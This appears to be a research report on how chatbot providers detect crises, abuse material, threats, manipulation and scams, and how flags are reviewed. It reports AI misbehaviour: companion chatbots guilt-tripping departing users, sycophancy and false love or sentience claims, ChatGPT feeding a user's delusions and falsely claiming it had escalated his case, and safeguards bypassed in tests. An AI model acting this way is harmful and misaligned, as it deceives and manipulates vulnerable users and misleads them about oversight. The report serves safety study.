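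The classifier is also less likely to detect abuse images of Black children than of other children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) examines the test results that OpenAI published with the classifier. It flagged 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing the gap, since other developers publish no comparable figures and their classifiers may be no better.

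Human review of flags cannot close this gap. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that its experts review material only when a classifier flags it, so they never see the images it misses. Better training data would help, but developers cannot simply collect it. American law prohibits them from testing their models with abuse material, even simulated material. OpenAI had to work with NCMEC to train and test the classifier on controlled data from past cases.

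Text is harder still, because its meaning depends on who is writing and why. OpenAI has seen users upload abuse images as part of a fictional roleplay, ask for detailed descriptions of such images, and request stories that sexualise children. It prohibits all of these, even when they are presented as fiction. But a child who describes being abused may use many of the same words as an adult who wants a sexual story. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, to produce guidance on how to answer such disclosures.

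OpenAI's new warnings in ChatGPT take some account of this uncertainty. When a user appears to be looking for abuse material, ChatGPT explains the consequences and points to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. If the user was flagged by mistake, this pause does far less damage than a report to the authorities would. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or such a report.

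### Recognising a crisis in one message

Detectors designed for mental health can perform much better than general moderation tools. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter from the health technology company Verily. The filter uses a language model to detect messages that show a crisis and classify the type of crisis.

The researchers generated 1,800 messages with language models. Half showed crises, including suicide, self-harm, abuse, psychosis and violence towards others, and half concerned routine health matters such as appointments and insurance. The researchers also used 794 messages written by people, from a dataset by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Clinicians checked all the labels. The researchers ran moderation tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA on both sets of messages.

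| Detector | Recall, Verily's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Recall, NVIDIA's messages | Specificity, NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA's moderation tool | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

On Verily's messages, OpenAI's tool raised one false alarm but missed 523 of the 900 crises. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because neither general tool covers all the kinds of crisis Verily included. NVIDIA's tool had an advantage on the second set, which contained some messages it was trained on.

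The fall in the Verily filter's specificity, from 99.2 to 85.9 percent, is the most important result for anyone planning to use it. One likely reason is that an insurance question is easier to recognise as harmless than the harmless messages in NVIDIA's set, which were about mental health. If 2 percent of messages showed a crisis, 72 percent of the filter's flags would be correct at the higher specificity but only about 12 percent at the lower.

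Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms rule out fully autonomous use. This seems too strict for showing a helpline banner but right for alerting anyone outside the chat. Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it.

Detectors also need an agreed definition of a crisis. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gathered about 239,000 inputs from 12 public datasets and drew a sample of 206 for experts to label and another of 2,046 for testing. The experts chose from six crisis categories (suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking) and a label for no crisis.

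Two experts chose the same label about 66 percent of the time on average. They disagreed most about anxiety. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis in half the cases. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with the experts 74 percent of the time. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from how the labels are defined, though it doesn't mean the model is a better judge than the experts.

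Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini label the test inputs and collected replies from five models, all now out of date. GPT-4o mini also graded the replies. In an earlier check, its scores on a five-point scale were within one point of human raters' 84 percent of the time. The share of replies it rated harmful ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 percent across the models. The models did worst overall on self-harm, where the share ranged from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 nano to 17.5 percent for Grok 4 Fast.

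A user mentioned having drafted a farewell letter and asked what else to do "before I'm gone". GPT-4o mini labelled this message as suicidal when its only task was to classify it, but when it had to reply, it treated the user as someone leaving a job and recommended handover notes and an exit interview. This is a good argument for running a separate detector instead of relying on the chatbot to notice danger as it answers.

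### Which emergencies chatbots rate too low

A company that detects a crisis also has to judge how urgent it is, which clinicians call triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on this task with 112 fictional cases, covering 28 types of case at four levels of urgency. A language model wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Each chatbot received one long message containing every relevant fact and had to choose between routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate help.

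The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 percent) too low, recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours in each case. Their explanations often described a person who was deteriorating severely or could no longer keep themselves safe, but the chatbots did not recommend immediate help because the message contained no active suicidal intent, current violence or other standard sign of an emergency. A person who is too confused to look after themselves can be in immediate danger without wanting to die, and a detector that looks mainly for suicidal intent will tend to miss them.

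The chatbots also reported high confidence in all 23 of these answers. A system that sends answers to a human reviewer only when the model reports low confidence would have sent none of them. The company would need another criterion for review, such as any sign that someone cannot care for themselves.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots chose the right level for only 20 percent of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. The clinicians who rated the cases also agreed less often at the intermediate levels. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more.

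Some of this error is easy to correct. The chatbots put the cases in a similar order of urgency but drew the lines between levels in different places. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used a fixed rule to adjust each chatbot's answers, accuracy improved and the chatbots recognised just as many emergencies. But the rule had been fitted to other messages about the same cases, so it may work less well on new cases.

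These results apply to the models rather than to finished products, which add their own instructions and safeguards. A separate study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underrated the urgency of more than half of emergencies. These emergencies were mostly medical rather than psychiatric, but the crisis alerts were unreliable too. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that they sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios and failed to appear in some higher-risk ones.

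### What Slingshot's numbers measure

Real conversations are a harder test than invented ones, but the results are easy to misread. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* reports that when Slingshot searched 20,000 Ash conversations, a language model judge flagged 800 as high risk, of which Ash's live detector had already caught 456. Clinicians confirmed 80 of the other 344 as misses, and Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

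That leaves three conversations, or 0.4 percent of the 800, in which both the detector and the reply failed. This figure measures the whole system, including Ash's replies, rather than the detector alone. Its denominator also includes 264 conversations that clinicians did not confirm as high risk, which lowers the percentage.

The detector's own recall is lower. If all 456 of its flags were correct, the most favourable assumption, the 800 conversations would contain 456 + 80 = 536 high-risk ones, and the detector would have caught 85 percent of them. If a quarter of the flags were false alarms, it would have caught 342 of 422, or 81 percent.

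Neither estimate includes high-risk conversations that the judge overlooked. If there were 100 of these and the live detector also missed them, its best possible recall would fall from 85 to 72 percent. Slingshot found no such misses in a smaller random sample, but that sample contained only six high-risk conversations, too few to rule them out.

The right number to use depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether users in danger saw a helpline should count the 77 good replies as successes. If it wants a person to review such cases, all 80 are failures, because none was flagged for review. The system figure also depends on the quality of Ash's replies. A general chatbot with the same detector and weaker replies would leave more than three people without help.

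### Indirect signs, fiction and coded language

The crisis messages in Verily's test were mostly easy to recognise, since 91 percent stated the risk directly. People in danger are often less direct. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models struggled with indirect requests, such as when a user asked about methods without mentioning their own state. Ruth's question about painkillers is this kind of request.

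Newer models still have this weakness. In an evaluation described in Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most still helped too readily with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that "models aren't great at detecting that."

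A suicide note written for a character in a novel can be word for word the same as a real one, so no improvement to a detector will let it distinguish the two from the note alone. It needs evidence from elsewhere in the conversation, or the chatbot has to ask. Accepting every claim of fiction makes a detector easy to fool, but if it ignores such claims, it will flag many novelists.

Tests by campaigners suggest that these weaknesses affect children too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) covers a November 2026 report by the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Harm, which tested ChatGPT with simulated child users. The group judged 41 percent of the responses harmful, and 82 percent when it used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards. ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old, and parents received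 almost none of the alerts the group expected. Because the group tested from outside, it could not tell whether the detector failed to flag the conversations or a later step stopped the alerts.

Slang is a smaller problem when it is widely known. About 77 of Verily's 900 crisis messages contained slang or masked language, such as "unalive" for killing oneself. The filter missed only nine crisis messages, so it must have caught at least 68 of these. But the researchers took the expressions from published studies and online communities, where a language model could have learned them. A model can't recognise a new expression, or a private code like the Ash user's shapes and colours, until somebody explains it.

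Detectors have been tested much less in languages other than English. Nelson and colleagues used only English messages. They say language models often transfer well to other languages, which is plausible, but a company should measure recall in Spanish or Hindi before it relies on a detector in that language. It should also test separately on messages that mix languages or use dialect.

### Long conversations

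All three crisis studies gave the software one block of text at a time. Verily's test used single messages, the triage test put every fact into one message, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues joined the user's side of longer conversations into one text, cut off after 40 messages. A company would therefore probably see worse results in long conversations, where Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that their models' safeguards weaken.

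Long conversations make detection harder in at least three ways. A detector that assesses each message separately cannot combine weak signs like Ruth's. A detector that reads only the most recent part of a conversation misses what came earlier. One that reads everything has to find a few important sentences among hundreds about quadratic equations and may give them too little weight.

The triage test supplied all the facts at the start, which removed another difficulty of real conversations. A person in distress may mention a plan only after an hour, or only when asked. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether the chatbots detect missing information, ask useful questions or change their assessment when a person gets worse. A chatbot that recognises 94 percent of emergencies from a complete description could recognise far fewer if it has to get the facts by questioning a frightened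 user.

### Threats to other people

There is much less evidence on detecting threats than on detecting suicide risk. Verily's dataset included 100 simulated messages about violence towards others. In *Between Help and Harm*, only 21 of the 2,044 inputs that received a final label expressed violent thoughts. Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies to these 3.2 percent of the time, but with so few inputs the true rate could be from about 1 to 11 percent.

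The category of violent thoughts is also too broad for decisions about public safety. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues include both people who fantasise about revenge and people who are frightened by unwanted images of hurting someone, which can be a symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Both groups may need help, but only the first is a plausible concern for the police, so a detector could find every case in the category without identifying who is dangerous.

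Companies have published little about how accurate their detectors are. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure. To work out the detectors' precision, outsiders would need to know how many conversations they flagged and how many of the referrals concerned real threats. Recall is even harder to measure, because a threat that nobody flagged usually becomes visible only if the person acts on it.

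Rijo reports that OpenAI will also have ChatGPT withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers, even when they show no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. This limits the damage from threats that the detectors miss, but it also means refusing some teenagers who have a harmless reason to ask.

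## Detecting manipulation, dependence and exploitation

Someone who makes a threat usually mentions the harm, but a chatbot that manipulates its user may send only friendly messages, and the user may enjoy them. For example, "I'm always here for you" is a kind thing to tell a user after she fails a test, but it is manipulative if the chatbot says it whenever she mentions seeing her friends.

### Why manipulation is hard to recognise

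The harm tends to build slowly. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) point out in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* that its effects can accumulate over months without showing up in tests of a single exchange.

Complaints are a poor way to detect manipulation because they come from users who regret what happened, while users who are still deceived are often satisfied. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two other institutions, used Claude models to rate conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations in which this potential was moderate or severe, and also to those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval fell well below average when users had already acted against their own values,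 which many of them regretted.

Training on such ratings can make the problem worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Trained readers also disagree, especially about how manipulative a conversation is. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5 and chose the same score for only six. Even so, the ratings almost perfectly separated conversations in which the chatbot had a hidden goal from ordinary ones. People may agree fairly well on whether a chatbot is manipulating someone, but much less on how severe the manipulation is.

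*CogManip* (2026) compared an AI judge with human annotators on 1,680 conversations. Some annotators used scores from 0 to 120, while the judge mostly stayed between 20 and 40. After the researchers put the scores on a common scale, the correlation was 0.459. The paper treats this as strong evidence that the judge is reliable, which seems generous because the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variation.

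*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used Google's Gemini to label how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users. Two authors also labelled a sample by hand, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini correctly identified only 31 or 46 percent of the replies that agreed with a user's belief, depending on which author's labels counted as correct, and tended to label the others as validation. For a user with delusions, this distinction matters most, because "that sounds frightening" comforts the person, while "they are following you" reinforces the delusion.

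### Who is manipulating whom

A company can find evidence that its chatbot is manipulating a user in the chatbot's replies, and it can respond by changing the model. If a user is using the chatbot to manipulate someone else, the replies are only drafts and the victim is outside the conversation, so the company has to work out what the user intends.

Some conversations involve both dependence and manipulation. Sharma and colleagues found a group of conversations in which Claude wrote users' romantic messages word for word, often over more than 50 exchanges. It also told users how long to wait before sending each message and suggested psychological manipulation tactics. These users were coming to depend on Claude, and the people they wrote to may have been won over by words and tactics that came from Claude. A detector that checks only for harm to the user would miss harm to the recipient.

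### Six patterns a detector can look for

A detector can look for patterns narrower than "manipulation", which is too broad a label for it to use. The answers in this table are judgments about how much a detector has to read.

| Pattern | Example | Is one message enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt or fear of missing out at a goodbye | "You're leaving already?" | Almost; the detector needs the goodbye and the reply |
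| Flattery | The chatbot calls an ordinary idea historic | No; it needs the rate over a whole conversation |
| Claims to be conscious or in love | "I love you too" | Yes, unless the user has set up a roleplay |
| Discouraging outside ties | "Your friends don't understand you like I do" | Occasionally; usually it needs weeks of history |
| Pressure to pay | An offer to upgrade at an intimate moment | No; it needs the conversation and the billing record |
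| Fishing for personal data | A question about where the user lives | No; it needs the task and the earlier questions |

### Guilt at the goodbye

The best evidence concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

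In five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, the chatbot said it was hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none.

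The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with scores between 0.91 and 1 for each app on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Both had co-written the study and drawn up the categories themselves, which probably helped. They also had to decide whether one reply tried to stop someone from leaving, which is easier than scoring a whole conversation for manipulation.

A detector could copy this design by using a list of phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg" to find where a user is leaving, then a classifier to check the chatbot's next reply. De Freitas and colleagues ran a list of 60 such phrases over real conversations with three chatbots and found a goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of them. The detector would have nothing to check in the other conversations, although goodbyes were more common in long ones.

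The tactics also prolong conversations. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra activity across the tactics, but enjoyment did not.

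The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measures success by the number of messages would count these arguments as engagement.

### Flattery and declarations of love

One compliment is harmless, so a detector has to measure how often flattery occurs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model. It labelled more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic and 21.2 percent as presenting the chatbot as sentient.

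Romantic messages tended to come in clusters. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This may be because romance keeps people talking, or because people who are already absorbed in the conversation are more likely to turn to romance.

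The study included only people who had been harmed, so these figures don't show how well a detector based on flattery would work. A flattery rate of 70 percent is a strong warning if ordinary users receive flattery in 5 percent of replies, but it is little evidence of harm if they receive it in 60 percent. Researchers need logs from both harmed and ordinary users to measure specificity.

A chatbot's claim to be conscious or in love is easier to act on, since a general-purpose chatbot has no need to make one. Moore and colleagues recommend that such chatbots never express romantic interest or misrepresent their sentience. The main difficulty is telling sincere statements from roleplay. The researchers went through many rounds of revision to help their labelling model do this, but it still made mistakes.

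### Isolation, money and personal data

A chatbot can draw a user away from friends without telling the user to drop them, by claiming to understand the user better than anyone else does. This claim is one of the 28 behaviours that Moore and colleagues tracked. A detector could check whether the user mentions friends less often over the weeks, but a decline may have another cause, such as a move to a new town.

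There is less evidence on pressure to pay. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, but their experiments measured time and messages rather than spending. The timing of an offer matters as much as its wording. An upgrade offer that would be ordinary advertising at noon exploits a weakness if it appears at 3 a.m., just after a user has said they can't bear to be alone.

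Fishing for personal data is similar, because a chatbot has to ask for the user's location to give a weather forecast. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used GPT-4o to label conversations for personal data, relationship and steering, among other things. Across all the tasks, human annotators agreed with each other 83.8 percent of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also failed on conversations that exceeded its input limit. Any detector with such a limit will miss the longest conversations, where slow harms have had the most time to develop.

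### Dependence in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues conducted the largest study of these harms in ordinary use, examining 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

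In the most severe cases of dependence, users consulted Claude before doing almost anything, even asking whether to shower or eat first. About 1,140 conversations, or 0.076 percent of the total, had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. In these conversations, Claude enthusiastically confirmed what the user already suspected, and the user then built on the confirmation. This happened far more often than Claude inventing falsehoods, which was rare.

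Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. A company could use this result to decide where to run its more expensive detectors.

The ratings are much less suitable for singling out individual users. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level separates moderate from severe. Small error rates also matter more when a harm is rare. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those 750 mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 1,140 cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

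Privacy restrictions limited the study to one conversation at a time. Someone who repeatedly asks an AI for permission to eat, across fifty short chats, might look untroubled in each one. A company would have to link the chats to find that person, which would intrude further on privacy.

### Testing the chatbot before release

A company can also test a model for manipulation before anyone uses it. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, since replaced by newer ones, with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. Three of the models also judged the 9,240 replies.

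On average, the models showed the behaviour in question 48 percent of the time. For "user retention", which means fostering a false sense of friendship, the average was 77 percent, ranging from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. These rates measure how models respond to provocation, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user meets such behaviour.

In DarkBench, sycophancy appeared in only 13 percent of the relevant replies, compared with more than 70 percent in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. The two studies defined sycophancy differently, but the format probably matters too. DarkBench tests a single reply to a single prompt, while the people in the logs had talked to their chatbots for months. A model could pass the benchmark and still flatter a user more and more over a long conversation.

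The choice of judge can also affect the results. When scoring bias towards a company's own products, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did. A company that audits its chatbot with its own model should check a sample of the results with another company's model.

### The Allan Brooks case

Nobody acted on such signals during the three-week spiral of Allan Brooks, the Canadian business owner mentioned in the discussion of automation. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that the transcript is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined.

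ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had made a mathematical discovery and found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that the fate of the world depended on him. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency. It also told him that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die.

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks's conversation took 300 hours. Over three to four weeks, that is roughly 11 to 14 hours a day. A simple timer would have flagged his use as unusual, but it could not have distinguished him from a novelist working long hours to meet a deadline.

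Brooks escaped his delusion by describing his theory to Gemini. Gemini received the whole fantastical story in its first message, while ChatGPT had helped to build it piece by piece, according to a *New York Times* passage reproduced by Longreads. The fresh start may have mattered more than the choice of chatbot. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Gemini was one of the models that encouraged the simulated user's delusions in a later study. A company could therefore give a summary of a long conversation to a model that has taken no part in it.

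Once Brooks understood what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked for proof, it claimed that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had added another manually. Hours later, it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as "a high-severity incident".

None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic flag existed. This kind of false promise is dangerous because a person who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features and testing whether they describe themselves honestly.

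Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the experience. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team, and received a general message about AI errors. He tried a third time, attaching excerpts from the conversation, and got no better response.

Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released publicly. The classifiers rated more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming that he was special, according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

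### From measurement to action

Adler's results show that software could have recognised the pattern, but he ran the classifiers months after the conversation ended. Nobody at OpenAI stepped in, and Landymore notes that the company had not said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations. Adler told Nolan that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

A classifier that runs after a conversation ends can be slow and can read all of it. Its results help a company compare models and find faults. A classifier meant to protect the current user has to run during the conversation, and it needs a threshold and an action to take when the score crosses the threshold.

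Choosing a threshold is difficult when a classifier flags 85 percent of messages, because sending every flag to a reviewer would be pointless. A better rule would count flagged replies and, for example, have the software act when 40 of the last 50 show unwavering agreement and the user's claims are also implausible. The second condition matters because a chatbot may rightly agree constantly with a competent programmer. The software could then have a separate model reassess the claims. It could also change the next reply and queue the conversation for a reviewer.

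Researchers have begun to test detectors that run during a conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a second model that uses the whole conversation so far to check each user message and each reply for signs of a one-sided emotional bond. It presents this as a feasibility study.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a chatbot followed a script that specified when to manipulate participants, some of whom saw a classifier's warnings as they chatted. Human coders found the intended tactic in only 88 percent of the scripted turns, and found manipulation in 2 percent of the turns meant to be neutral. The script was therefore an imperfect answer key, and the researchers counted the classifier's departures from it as disagreements instead of errors. The right answer will be even harder to establish in real conversations, which have no script.

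### Scams

With scams, an AI company has to judge the user rather than the chatbot. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report covered dating scams and fake lawyers, and the company responded by banning accounts. The account is the right unit to judge because a single request seldom reveals a scammer. For example, a shy man and a professional fraudster might both ask for a warm good-morning message in Indonesian.

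An account's history can distinguish a fraudster from an honest user. The fraudster may send versions of the same message to thirty names, invent a different job for each, and later ask for help explaining why a payment must go through a particular website. Fraudsters may also work in shifts, using the same script across several accounts.

A rough calculation shows how much the extra evidence helps. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a romance scammer, and each of three signs is 20 times as common among scammers as among other users. An account with one sign has about a 0.2 percent chance of belonging to a scammer. If the signs are independent, an account with all three has about a 44 percent chance, because the signs multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20, from about 1:10,000 to 8,000:10,000. In practice the signs overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

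Even 44 percent is not enough for a permanent ban, but it justifies an investigation. An investigator can gather evidence that is not in the chat by looking up the website, comparing the account with others and checking whether victims have reported the same names. They may also find an innocent explanation, such as a novelist writing about fraud or a charity preparing training material. A temporary limit on the account can protect possible victims in the meantime, and the user needs a way to appeal.

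### Could a detector apply the law?

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. This is narrower than the summary by Kran and colleagues, who describe the ban as covering techniques that push people into unwanted behaviour or deceive them into decisions. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

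A detector can help with only part of this test. It can find a deceptive technique, such as a false claim to be in love, but it cannot determine from the transcript what the user would otherwise have decided or how much harm followed.

An experiment can supply some of the missing evidence. De Freitas and colleagues gave one group an ordinary farewell and other groups manipulative ones, then compared the groups to see how much the tactics changed behaviour on average. A regulator could ask a company to run the same kind of test on its product. But eighty extra seconds of chat would hardly count as significant harm, so the regulator would also need evidence of lost money, lost sleep or damaged health.

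China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services began as a draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025. Besides setting duties towards users in crisis, the draft prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' dignity or mental health, and using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It also barred companies from designing services to addict users or replace their social lives.

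This wording is closer to the patterns that a detector can look for. Making a user feel guilty for saying goodbye is a plausible example of an emotional trap. But someone still has to decide which decisions are unreasonable, and a detector cannot identify a design goal from a conversation. The evidence of that goal is in the company's internal documents, such as its targets for product teams.

### Dividing the work

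Software is better than people at counting patterns, because no reviewer could read 1.5 million conversations or notice that guilt-inducing farewells had doubled after an update. In many cases the company can then change the chatbot without identifying any individual victim. For example, a polite goodbye does users almost no harm, so the company can replace the guilt-inducing ones without proving that a particular user was vulnerable.

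Software can also help write the correction. Chia and colleagues altered the internal activity of three small open models to make them respond harmfully to people in crisis. They then used another model to draft protective instructions and refined them over ten rounds, keeping the versions that made the replies safer. The instructions significantly reduced harmful responses. Larger commercial models may behave differently, so a company would have to repeat the test on its own product, using long conversations.

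The company needs people when it has to judge an individual. In the study by Moore and colleagues, two researchers read all 133 messages that the language model labelled as violent thoughts and rejected 51 of the labels. A company that acted on every label would have wrongly treated many of those messages as dangerous. Judging intent requires similar care, since telling whether a user is a lonely man, a novelist or a fraudster may require evidence that only an investigator can gather.

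Human involvement helps only if the right person sees the case. Brooks reported the harm in plain words and offered the full transcript. His email reached support staff, who answered with advice about settings. Software could easily have recognised the email as urgent and sent it to the safety team.

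## Reviewing flags and finding what the detectors missed

To get a case like Brooks's to the right person, a company has to decide in advance who reads each kind of case, how much of it they see and what they may do. It also has to look for harmful conversations that no detector flagged.

### From flag to decision

In April 2026 OpenAI described how it reviews ChatGPT conversations for possible violence. Suppose a man asks how to get through the locked door of an office, and a classifier flags the question. A trained reviewer looks at the question, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in his earlier behaviour. If he has just explained that he left his keys inside, the reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority. If he has asked for help to hurt someone there, OpenAI disables his account, bans any others he has and tries to stop him from opening new ones, though he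 can appeal.

The man might instead have written that his former manager deserves to suffer, and asked what time she leaves work. The reviewer can refer such a case for a deeper investigation, which assesses the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI keeps the criteria flexible because a user who plans violence may not mention all three of the target, the means and the timing. With a strict checklist, investigators would be more consistent, but they would clear a user who left out one item.

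OpenAI's account does not include the criteria or the number of flags that staff read, so it is unclear whether software discards some flags before staff see them.

### What other companies disclose

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes combining classifiers with human review. Anthropic has a separate protocol for suicide and self-harm, under which software shows a crisis banner. The protocol mentions internal procedures for judging how specific and imminent a risk is, but only for concerns raised in other ways, such as a user report. It does not specify whether anyone reads the conversation that triggered the banner.

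Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for breaches of any of its policies. It received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11 percent) succeeded. The share of all bans that were mistaken could be higher or lower, because many people never appeal. Appeal figures also don't cover harmful accounts that stayed open.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives the most direct warning about human readers, telling users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Reviewers, including contractors, read a subset of chats to improve the service, keep it safe and enforce its rules. Users can opt out of review for improving the service, but not of review for safety. Meta's terms for its AI products also warn that people or automated systems may review conversations.

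TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbot characters, has said it removes characters that break its rules, both on its own initiative and after user reports. Its Safety Center page gives no moderation criteria, thresholds or description of human review, according to ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation Framework Disclosure*. In an older investigation, Futurism found that characters its reporters had flagged to the company, including one posing as a sexually predatory uncle, were still online.

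In these documents, none of the five companies reports how many safety reviewers it employs, how often they are wrong or how often they overrule the software. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some data on moderation, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai.

### Designing the review

A reviewer needs to see more than Ruth's question about painkillers, but much of the three conversations has nothing to do with her safety. A reasonable compromise is to show the reviewer the flagged message and its conversation first, and let them open the other two after recording a reason.

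The order of the queue matters most when reviewers are busy. A good score for ranking cases is the probability of harm times the harm each hour of delay would add, divided by the hours the case takes to read. Ranking by the detector's confidence is worse because it would put a near-certain scam ahead of a possible suicide. Suppose Ruth's case has a 60 percent chance of being dangerous, each hour of delay would add 20 units of harm if it is, and reading takes half an hour. It scores 0.6 × 20 ÷ 0.5 = 24. A scam with a probability of 90 percent, 1 unit of harm per hour of delay and a reading time of six minutes scores 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so Ruth's case comes first.

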